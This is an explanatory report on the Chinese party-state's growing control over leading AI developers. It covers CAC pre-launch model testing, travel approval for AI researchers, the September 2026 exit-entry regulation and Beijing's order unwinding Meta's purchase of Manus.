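# Chinese Party-State Control over Leading AI Developers

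## What would a state takeover of an AI developer look like?

China's most capable AI models come from about nine companies, all run as businesses and most founded by private entrepreneurs. The Chinese party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, tests their chatbots before launch, invests in some of the companies and can punish any of them. Its involvement has grown since early 2025. It has restricted researchers' travel, blocked a foreign takeover, bought shares and discussed limits on releasing models abroad.

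Some writers on AI forecast that military and intelligence agencies will take over the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, as those models grow more powerful. They reason that no government will let a private company control a system that can break into foreign networks or help plan a war.

Whether China is an example of a state takeover depends on how the term is defined. Here, a security takeover means that a military, intelligence or security body gains the final say over a developer's staff, models or computing power, whoever owns the shares. Steering is a weaker form of control in which the state directs firms through permits, money, guidance and pressure but leaves them privately run.

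### The developers

Five of the nine are start-ups. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese share registers by a commercial data firm, classes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu as the independent challengers to the older internet platforms. Their independence is relative, since Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, and both companies build competing models.

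| Developer | Founder | City | Main models | Private or listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Hangzhou | DeepSeek V4 | Private |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Beijing | Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | Private |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Shanghai | Step series | Private |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Shanghai | MiniMax H3 | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | A group from Tsinghua University | Beijing | GLM-5.3 | Listed in Hong Kong |
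| Alibaba | Jack Ma | Hangzhou | Qwen3.8 | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent | Pony Ma | Shenzhen | Hunyuan | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Baidu | Robin Li | Beijing | ERNIE 5.1 | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming | Beijing | Doubao, Seedance 2.5 | Private |

The last column may soon change. DeepSeek completed a $15 billion private funding round in October 2026 and may list in Shanghai, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Moonshot has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost relayed in The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

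The state might want different things from different companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs China's most popular chatbot, Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users according to The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026). DeepSeek began in 2023 as a hedge fund's side project and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a low-cost model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu publish open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists current releases from all four. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.1 closed. Nobody can recall weights after they are published, so an agency that wants a say over an open model has to get it before release.

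### The agencies

Six bodies recur in the story.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, including online content, personal data and public AI services.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade and foreign investment, and it licenses exports of controlled goods and technology.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) writes the economic plans and coordinates policy across ministries.
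- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the technology industry.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the main civilian intelligence agency and also hunts foreign spies at home.
- The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces, and it answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

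The MSS and the PLA are security bodies. The CAC is not, although it carries out "security assessments" of AI products and its leadership doubles as a Communist Party office. Those assessments largely concern content and data, and the CAC commands neither spies nor soldiers. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is harder to classify because it is a security body that also takes part in ordinary regulation. *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), AGORA's translation of China's main rules on chatbots, lists the ministry as one of seven signatories, alongside the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the education ministry, but signing a rule does not amount to controlling a company.

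### A ladder of control

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, outlines how the United States might move in stages from private AI companies to state ones. The government would first gain visibility into the companies, then require its permission for certain acts, then integrate the companies into its own operations. It would nationalise them only if these steps fell short or a crisis broke out. The same sequence applies to China, with a small change at the top.

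| Step | What the state can do | A sign that outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Learn what a developer is building and how its models behave | The company has to file reports or open its model to official testers |
| Permission | Stop a particular act, such as a launch, a trip or a sale | The company delays or drops a plan because it lacks an approval |
| Direction | Decide what the company works on from day to day | Officials move staff or computing power to a task that the company did not choose |
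| Command | Have the final say, as owner or by order | A state body replaces the chief executive, or takes charge of the models, over the founder's objection |

A company is rarely on the same step of the ladder in everything it does. It may need permission to launch a chatbot but not to hire an engineer, so the ladder is best applied to one activity at a time, such as travel, finance, chips, releases or military work.

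Permission is also hard to distinguish from direction in practice, because an agency can shape a product without giving an instruction if it keeps refusing approval until the company changes the product. The difference is that under a permission regime the company proposes a plan and the state approves or rejects it, whereas under direction the plan comes from the state.

The ladder measures how much control the state has, but not which part of the state has it. If the NDRC told a developer which chips to buy, that would be direction by an economic planner. The forecast of a security takeover would be correct only if a security body had control at the top step.

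### Why ownership and command are separate questions

The last stage of the American ladder is formal nationalisation, which a reader could confirm in company registers. The Chinese ladder changes this slightly, to "command", because a company in China can be registered as private while the state commands it, or as state-owned while the state does not.

Owning shares in a company does not always bring control over it. WireScreen distinguishes between who is registered as a shareholder, who ultimately holds the economic interest, and who casts the votes, which a single percentage tends to blur. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, controls the company even though his vehicles held only 22.7 per cent of its shares after a share sale in July 2026, because those shares carry extra votes (72.1 per cent of the total at the time of listing). A public investor, such as a pension fund, may own a few per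 cent of a start-up and have no say in it. The state could use its shareholdings and party committees inside companies to pass on orders, but their existence does not prove that anyone is giving orders.

The state can also exert power over a developer without owning shares in it. The Cairo Review essay lists tools Beijing already has to shape a private company's behaviour, including cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. With these tools, the government has little need to seize a company. A blunt takeover could also ruin what makes the company valuable, since the best developers depend on room to experiment and on engineers who could leave.

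The essay names conditions under which Beijing might go further, including a company that becomes indispensable and resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, an American leap in capability, and loss of control over computing power, for example through clusters abroad. Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions, and would expropriate only a company that had become unmanageable. The argument rests on published policy and incentives, and Chinese leaders could reason otherwise. But it does explain why looking for nationalisation decrees would be the wrong way to detect a takeover.

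State ownership is also easier to detect than state command. A transfer of shares in a Chinese operating company appears in a public register, though an analyst may have to trace several layers of funds to find the final owner. An official can give an order by telephone without leaving a public record. A lack of evidence that the state has bought a developer is therefore fairly good reason to think it has not, but a lack of evidence of secret orders is a much weaker reason to think there were none.

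### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The party-state had shown that it could force major changes on technology companies without buying them. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, at the last minute. They then forced Ant to restructure, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That July the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, days after the company listed its shares in the United States. State entities also took board seats at some technology companies.

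A history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, attributes the timing to officials' confidence in the country's AI industry and economy. Because Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, officials believed that China could impose strict rules without losing its place in AI. They also believed that the economy, which grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, could absorb the damage. The CAC, until then a minor player in AI policy, became the dominant regulator. In March 2022 it brought in rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts and videos a user sees, and required companies to file their algorithms in a new registry.

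On the ladder, halting the Ant listing was a refusal of permission, and the forced restructuring was at least direction. The episode is good evidence that a Chinese founder cannot hold out against the state. But because financial, competition and internet regulators carried out the intervention, it is weak evidence that security agencies are the ones who step in.

### Security review and filing since 2023

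OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 undid the first kind of confidence just as the economy was weakening. Developers could still bargain successfully with their regulator in 2023. The CAC's draft rules for generative AI, published that April, would have required them, among other things, to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which nobody could do. Scholars objected in public, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied in private. The final Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, require only that developers take effective measures to increase those qualities.

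The rules as adopted cover services offered to the public in mainland China and do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to that public (Article 2). A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities (Article 17). Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request (Article 19). An agency can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious (Article 21).

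Experts disagreed for a time about how much power this gives the CAC. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, citing practising lawyers, argued that many companies merely had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which makes the filing in effect a licence. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise asked Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in the first half of 2024. Their answers support Sheehan's view. The old algorithm registration was largely a formality, but the CAC had added a second, much tougher filing for public chatbots. Before launch, the company gives officials test accounts to try the model, then retrains it, sometimes over several rounds, until they are satisfied.

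The lawyers disagreed on details, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or forward the paperwork to Beijing, but they agreed that the procedure kept changing. The authorities publish only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. There may be no outright refusals, since a company that falls short can adjust its model and try again.

The tests are mostly about politics. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they involve thousands of questions on sensitive topics, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination, and a model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". The police took part in an earlier version of the review, which drew on a 2018 procedure for new technologies. According to Bit Wise, that arrangement was temporary, and the CAC alone enforced the filing after the final rules came out.

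The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for the total of 302 in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that the total had reached 346 by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The Carnegie history interprets the faster pace of approvals as a sign that officials had grown confident they could control what chatbots say.

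So by early 2025 the state could monitor public chatbots in China and decide which ones to allow, through a civilian regulator focused on content. These rules gave the state no comparable control over what companies trained internally. In December 2024 The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, still described Beijing's approach to AI development as more hands-off than the stakes would suggest, with the government mostly coordinating and regulating. It added that this could change if a Chinese model reached the top of the field.

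### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, February 2025

DeepSeek released R1 the following month. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs at a symposium in Beijing. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) reports that it was the first such high-level meeting since 2018. Xinhua's official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), names six business leaders who spoke, including the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. None of the six was the founder of a leading AI developer. But Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* used television footage to identify Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek in the front row, along with Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma.

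RIETI, a Japanese research institute, interpreted Liang's presence as a sign that AI had become a core part of national strategy, and Jack Ma's return as a sign that the government was moving from strict regulation of private business towards support. Xi's language was warmer than that of the crackdown years, but it still placed the party above private firms. He promised them equal treatment under the law, called on entrepreneurs to be patriotic, and repeated the party's formula of "encouraging, supporting and guiding" the private sector. Liang's front-row seat is evidence of his standing with the leadership, but not of who decides what DeepSeek builds.

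The meeting also left unclear whether Beijing would tighten or loosen control. According to the Carnegie history, Beijing tightens control when its technological confidence and the economy are strong, and loosens it when both are weak. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI, but growth was fragile and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. Early reports of tighter control concerned DeepSeek, where some employees had reportedly handed in their passports.

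## Which AI researchers need permission to leave China?

Some founders, researchers and executives at China's private AI companies reportedly need official permission before each trip abroad. The main source, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (26 May 2026), relies on unnamed people and gives Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of affected companies. According to a second Bloomberg report, published in September, the requirement now covers some of their spouses and children. The government has published no list of names, and Bloomberg could not establish how widely the requirement applies.

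Researchers who need travel approval can still attend a conference abroad if the authorities agree, whereas an exit ban forbids them to leave China at all. China publishes its rules on exit bans, which it widened in September 2026, but it has not announced that private-sector AI researchers need approval to travel.

### From advice to approval

The earliest measure advised against travel but did not forbid it. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* attributes the advice to fears that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would detain executives as bargaining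 chips. The last fear had a precedent. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years.

News emerged in March 2025 that DeepSeek employees were handing in their passports, which The Next Web described as the first publicly reported case of its kind. The Information reported the same month that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and had warned recruiters not to approach its staff. These accounts also rest on unnamed sources.

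The measures in Zhejiang controlled who could approach DeepSeek's staff inside China, and were not necessarily aimed at foreigners. A warning to recruiters protects DeepSeek from losing staff to Alibaba and ByteDance as much as to Meta or OpenAI. Provincial officials may have mainly wanted to keep the staff of their most famous start-up together.

The evidence is weakest for the next step, restrictions on DeepSeek's executives. *China Locks Down AI Talent*, a blog post by AI Tool Briefing, reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, decided in December 2025 to hold executives' passports. The post credits Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's May 2026 article does not include this claim. Executives may well have faced limits by then, since other staff had reportedly given up their passports nine months earlier, but the date and details are unconfirmed.

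Before 2026, some AI engineers in the private sector had to tell the authorities about planned trips but did not necessarily have to wait for an answer. Bloomberg reported in May that government agencies had begun to require advance approval and had told a mix of start-up founders, researchers and executives that the new requirement applied to them. This change moves the state up the ladder of control, from seeing what a researcher is doing to deciding whether to permit it.

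The second Bloomberg report appeared on 28 September 2026. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news story, gives the fullest summary of it. According to that summary, the spouses and children of AI and chip executives whose work the government considers critical to state security must get Beijing's permission before going abroad, even for a short trip. Two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to clear their relatives' trips, and the government reportedly plans to add more people over time.

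The September report did not describe a ban on all travel by these families. Writing for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, 黃 (2026) noted in *怕都跑去美國？* that it was also unclear whether the relatives of every restricted specialist faced the same rule. Several specialists and their families could total a few dozen people.

### Who holds the passport, and who approves the trip?

High-Flyer reportedly held the passports of DeepSeek's staff, as state-owned enterprises do with their senior executives. An engineer who wants to travel abroad then has to ask the company for the passport. Staff were told that their work might expose them to information that counts as a state or commercial secret. The Next Web describes the practice as sometimes a company policy and sometimes government guidance, with little difference between the two.

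It is doubtful that the practice of collecting passports has spread beyond DeepSeek. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, wrote in May 2026 that top engineers at other private companies were also surrendering their passports. But Bloomberg mentioned passports only in describing state-owned enterprises, and reported that employees at the private companies needed approval to travel. A company could enforce that requirement by collecting passports, or it could let employees keep them and rely on their fear of the consequences.

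Border police enforce a formal exit ban whether or not the employer has approved the trip. In an analysis of the new regulation, Huiyi Song and Chenxi Guan (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun write that a public official who travels without the employer's approval, or fails to return a passport to the employer's safe, has generally committed an internal disciplinary offence. They add that border officers can stop a traveller only when a competent authority has imposed a restriction and notified the immigration service.

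Nobody has explained which of these methods is used to enforce the approval requirement for AI researchers. Bloomberg did not describe any check at the airport, although AI Tool Briefing sums up the new system as "No clearance, no boarding pass". A researcher who tried to leave without approval might be stopped at passport control, or might get through and face trouble on returning.

| Control | What it demands of the researcher | Who applies it | Evidence that it reaches AI researchers |
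|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Avoid a destination, so far the United States | Officials | Unnamed sources |
| Reporting | Tell the authorities about a planned trip | Officials | Unnamed sources |
| Passport custody | Ask the employer for the passport | The employer, perhaps on official guidance | Unnamed sources, for DeepSeek only |
| Travel approval | Get permission before each trip | Government agencies that no report names | Unnamed sources, in two Bloomberg reports |
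| Exit ban | Stay in China until the ban ends | State Council departments and other authorities, through the border police | A published regulation, and press reports about two founders of the start-up Manus |

Which agency approves travel is unknown, and its identity matters most for the question of a security takeover. Bloomberg referred only to "relevant authorities". Its reporters asked the industry ministry, MIIT, for comment and got no reply, but their request does not show that MIIT runs the system. If the Ministry of State Security decided who could travel, an intelligence agency could block researchers' trips, though it would still be far from controlling what they build.

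China restricted travel by citizens in other sensitive jobs for years before it applied similar rules to AI. Bloomberg listed prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms among those already restricted. 헤럴드경제's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), a South Korean report, describes earlier travel limits on people who handled key national technologies and on their relatives, so the controls on the families of AI workers also extend an existing practice.

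Unlike the older restrictions, those on AI researchers apply to private companies, whose staff do not have an official's duty to serve the state. The authorities also select people individually, based on how important they judge each one to be to the country, whereas the older rules mostly went by rank or employer. A young engineer who knows how to train a large model cheaply could therefore need permission to leave when a vice-president for sales does not.

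Selecting people individually also makes the restriction harder to escape. A state firm's control over a manager is justified by the manager's post, so that justification ends when the manager leaves, though people in sensitive positions must first complete handover procedures. An AI researcher who resigns still has the valuable knowledge. None of the reports explains how a person gets off the list or whether anyone can appeal.

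### The exit and entry regulation of September 2026

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a 19-article regulation on leaving and entering the country. Premier Li Qiang had signed it, and it took effect on 15 September, as Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced. Most of it has little to do with AI. According to Song and Guan, officials presented it mainly as a response to problems with the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners, and the agencies that arrange visas and passports.

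The third paragraph of Article 4 is the part that matters to AI developers. In Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it applies to a Chinese citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" and thereby "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The commerce ministry or another competent department of the State Council "may decide to deny the person permission to leave the country".

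So a ban requires both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to industrial or technological security. The danger need not have materialised, because the official Chinese text, in 新华网's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), uses the word *keneng* ("may" or "possibly"). Song and Guan conclude that the authorities cannot use this provision against someone merely because of their occupation or employer. The provision does not cover a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule.

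The provision still gives the departments wide discretion. "Other regulations" is an open category. Another paragraph of Article 4 allows bans on people whom the police have already detained for passport fraud or illegal border crossing, but the technology paragraph mentions no earlier penalty or court judgment. The department that wants to stop an engineer can apparently decide for itself that the engineer broke the rules. The regulation also sets no time limit on technology bans, although bans for passport fraud, or for endangering national security while abroad, last six months to three years.

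Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must normally give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, objects that someone who does not know about a ban cannot realistically ask a court to review it. His comments appear in 阿波罗新闻网's *快逃！中共出境新规藏骇人之处* (2026), a repost of a Taiwanese newspaper story. Secrecy is particularly likely in AI cases because the government justifies these controls on national security grounds.

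Gao also warns that the regulation gives power to provincial governments, which may apply it inconsistently. This concern does not apply to the technology provision, because provinces can impose bans only on people who have broken the law abroad in ways that endanger national security or interests. Central government departments decide on bans for breaches of technology rules.

In an official question-and-answer text carried by the share-trading platform Webull, the government explained the technology provision by listing people who illegally transfer technology overseas after leaving China among the problems the regulation addresses. Days before the rules took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China tried to calm the public by writing online that they were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not at ordinary travellers, according to the Associated Press report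 *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), carried by ABC News.

Public worry had begun weeks before that post, when the new provision was not yet in force. In August, Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, told the Globe and Mail that he had felt no panic until warnings about 15 September filled his social media (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026).

The regulation may change companies' behaviour even if the ministry bans few people from leaving. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (陈, 段 and 解, 2026), another Han Kun analysis, advises companies to check before staff go abroad whether a posting, training course or technical guidance there would involve controlled technology. It links the provision to new rules on overseas investment, in force since July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff abroad as a way of exporting prohibited technology.

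Song and Guan go further and ask whether a conversation, a laptop or remote access to a company's systems could count as a transfer. They recommend pre-departure checks for core technical staff, written records of what each traveller may discuss, and a review before anyone joins a foreign competitor. A company that took this advice would run its own approval system, even if no official had put its researchers on a list. Outsiders could easily mistake that system for a government order.

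### What the published law does not explain

The regulation cannot be the source of the approvals that Bloomberg described in May, because the State Council had not yet published it. Song and Guan also point out that it introduces no new system for approving departures. Its technology provision applies only to a person who has committed a breach, while the reported practice requires advance approval for trips by people who have broken no rule, and by their spouses and children.

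The regulation does not cover a child who wants to go on holiday, because the child has not violated an export control. If officials refuse the trip, they need a different legal basis, or they are relying on informal pressure. Some coverage misses this difference, including *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), which treats the regulation as the legal basis for the later measures, including those on families.

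Two older laws could provide a legal basis for the travel restrictions. Article 12 of the 2013 exit and entry law lets State Council departments stop a citizen from leaving if they judge that the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the citizen has not broken export rules. The State Secrets Law requires people who handle classified information to get approval before they go abroad. If the authorities had designated leading AI researchers as such people, requiring approval for the researchers' own trips would have a clear legal basis. The justification given to staff mentioned state secrets, which fits that explanation, but no report confirms it, and it would not obviously cover the researchers' children.

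*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, describes Article 4 of the new regulation as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who might threaten national security, even someone who has not broken a specific rule such as an export control. This is hard to reconcile with the wording, since each paragraph of Article 4 begins with some unlawful act. The 2013 law does contain this broader power. The difference may be small for a researcher at the airport, because an official who could not use one provision could turn to the other.

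### How strong is the evidence?

The regulation's text is public, but how China uses it is uncertain. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that its terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would learn how China applied them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The best-known exit bans in the AI industry, on two founders of Manus during the inquiry into its sale to Meta, came before the regulation and are also known from press reports.

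The evidence that some AI researchers need approval to travel abroad comes from one news organisation, Bloomberg. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's May report, as Ghosh noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek and MIIT did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Dozens of articles in several languages have since repeated the story, but those that give a source lead back to Bloomberg, so they do not corroborate it.

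There are still good reasons to believe the core of the reporting. Bloomberg published new details four months later, including descriptions from two sources of notices to specific people. The practice resembles China's longstanding treatment of nuclear scientists. It also fits the direction of published policy. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, took the September regulation as another sign of how serious China is about stopping the transfer of key technology and know-how. Gao argues that the regulation confirms earlier reports of travel limits on AI researchers. The regulation makes those reports more plausible, but a power to punish breaches does not prove that a list of approved travellers exists.

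Some prominent people at private AI companies therefore probably need approval to travel, but how many is unknown. The Next Web wrote that the controls had grown from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers, but it gave no source for the larger number, and Bloomberg's account is compatible with a much shorter list. The starting date is also uncertain. Some summaries of the September report put it at the beginning of 2026, while the May article said agencies had begun to impose the restrictions but didn't give a month.

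### Do the restrictions keep talent in China?

The restrictions probably make emigration harder for the people on the list. American companies have offered leading AI researchers pay packages worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society's magazine that it is unsurprising that China wants to stop its talent from leaving. A researcher who cannot travel freely will find it harder to meet an American employer, and one who has permission to attend a conference may hesitate to stay abroad if their family needs separate permission to follow. According to 吳, some observers suspect that the September extension is really meant to stop whole families from fleeing.

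Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University, interviewed for the same article, sees the restrictions as an attempt to protect capabilities China already has, not just to catch up with the United States. This strengthens the retention argument, because a country that does more of the world's best AI work has more to lose when a team moves abroad.

The opposing argument is that the restriction could prompt people who are not yet on the list to leave. Because the authorities choose researchers for their importance, a student or junior engineer can avoid the restriction by leaving before becoming important. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers, and that companies might find it harder to recruit. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* likewise suggested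 that the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect.

Researchers already abroad face a similar choice. Walsh says China has done a "very good job" of attracting AI talent home in recent years, but suspects that the moves may now be "one way journeys". Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a generously funded AI institute in Beijing. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, cites Zhu's move as proof that money and opportunity can bring people back. Yen accepts that the new restrictions may help China keep key staff, but warns scientists that returning can mean losing the freedom to leave. He recalls the rocket materials scientist Yao Tongbin and the nuclear weapons scientist Deng Jiaxian, who came home after 1949 and were persecuted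 in the Cultural Revolution.

Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (quoted in Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). China is using both, so a rise in the number of researchers who stay would not show that the travel restrictions had worked, because higher pay and better laboratories at home could have the same effect.

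All of these are predictions by outsiders. None of the coverage names a Chinese researcher who missed a conference, turned down a job or emigrated early because of the restrictions, though people in that position have good reason to keep quiet. The only statistic that seems relevant, cited by The Next Web, is an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States. It doesn't show the effect of the restrictions, because most of that period came before any of these measures and it also included the pandemic and changes in American visa policy and Chinese salaries.

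A better test would be to track Chinese AI graduates year by year and compare how many went abroad, and how many came back, before and after May 2026. Retention of today's leading engineers should show up quickly in these figures, but the loss of younger ones would take several years to appear because the people most likely to leave early are still students.

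## Can a Chinese AI company move abroad, be sold or take foreign money?

China also restricts how its AI companies leave. In April 2026 the NDRC, the economic planning commission, ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. New rules on investing abroad followed in June, and the securities regulator has pressed companies to drop their holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands. A Chinese AI company can still raise foreign money, but selling control to an American buyer has become very risky, even if the company has already left China.

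### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the web, writes reports and does other tasks on its own. Part of its value lay in software that coordinates several AI models. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, is not one of the nine leading developers. The company was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to the South China Morning Post story *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). When Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny.

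Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus in May 2025. Manus then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let Manus's parent company get around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms, so American rules as well as Chinese ones gave Manus a reason to leave.

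Manus's founders dissolved the original Chinese company, moved the core team to Singapore and set up new holding companies there and in the Cayman Islands, according to *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis. Blockport's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2B Manus Deal* reports that they also laid off dozens of employees.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), by Kenneth Zhou of the Beijing law firm JunHe, calls the acquisition "proposed", but O'Melveny writes that the sale closed in December. O'Melveny is probably right, since Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices before Beijing ruled on the deal.

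### The order to undo the sale

The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Blockport, citing unnamed people familiar with the case, reports that in March regulators summoned Manus executives to meetings and stopped two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from leaving China.

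On 27 April the NDRC published its one-sentence decision, which prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. The decision gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted. Meta had said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

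The decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which shows that Beijing relied on its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. As Zhou explains, these rules require a foreign investor to notify the authorities before gaining control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including key technologies and important internet services. A stake of less than half counts as control if it gives the investor real influence over decisions, staff, finance or technology. The office can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and it can require the parties to return everything to how it was before the deal.

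Other Chinese laws would have been less useful to Beijing. O'Melveny points out that controls on technology exports and data transfers do not allow regulators to reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does, but regulators would have had to conduct a long inquiry, find evidence of harm to competition and publish an explanation.

A law on foreign investment in China does not obviously cover an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Zhou argues that Chinese regulators look at where a company developed its core technology and where its key staff, data and research are, not just where its parent is registered. O'Melveny finds a hint of the same reasoning in the order, which refers to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company. These are lawyers' inferences about what the NDRC thought, because the order is so short.

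Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* calls the review a weapon that Beijing had never publicly used before. According to O'Melveny, Meta's acquisition of Manus was the first completed deal that China had used these rules to undo.

### How could Beijing enforce it?

The formal penalties look weak against a company that has left China. Zhou mentions credit-related sanctions for those who disobey a review decision, but these would matter little to a firm with no business in the country. The authorities could put pressure on the founders more easily. If the report about Xiao and Ji is correct, the two men, whose skills Meta had paid for, could not leave China while the authorities considered the case. Meta complied with Beijing's order, so Beijing did not need a court in Singapore or California to enforce it.

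By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to wind the product down, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus told users it would delete data some of them had generated since the day of the sale, and gave them until 23 August to copy it.

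The founders were back in control by September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026). The company remained in Singapore and described itself as an independent agent lab. Its ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent was under discussion as a possible largest shareholder. It is not publicly known how many employees returned from Meta or whether Xiao and Ji can travel freely again.

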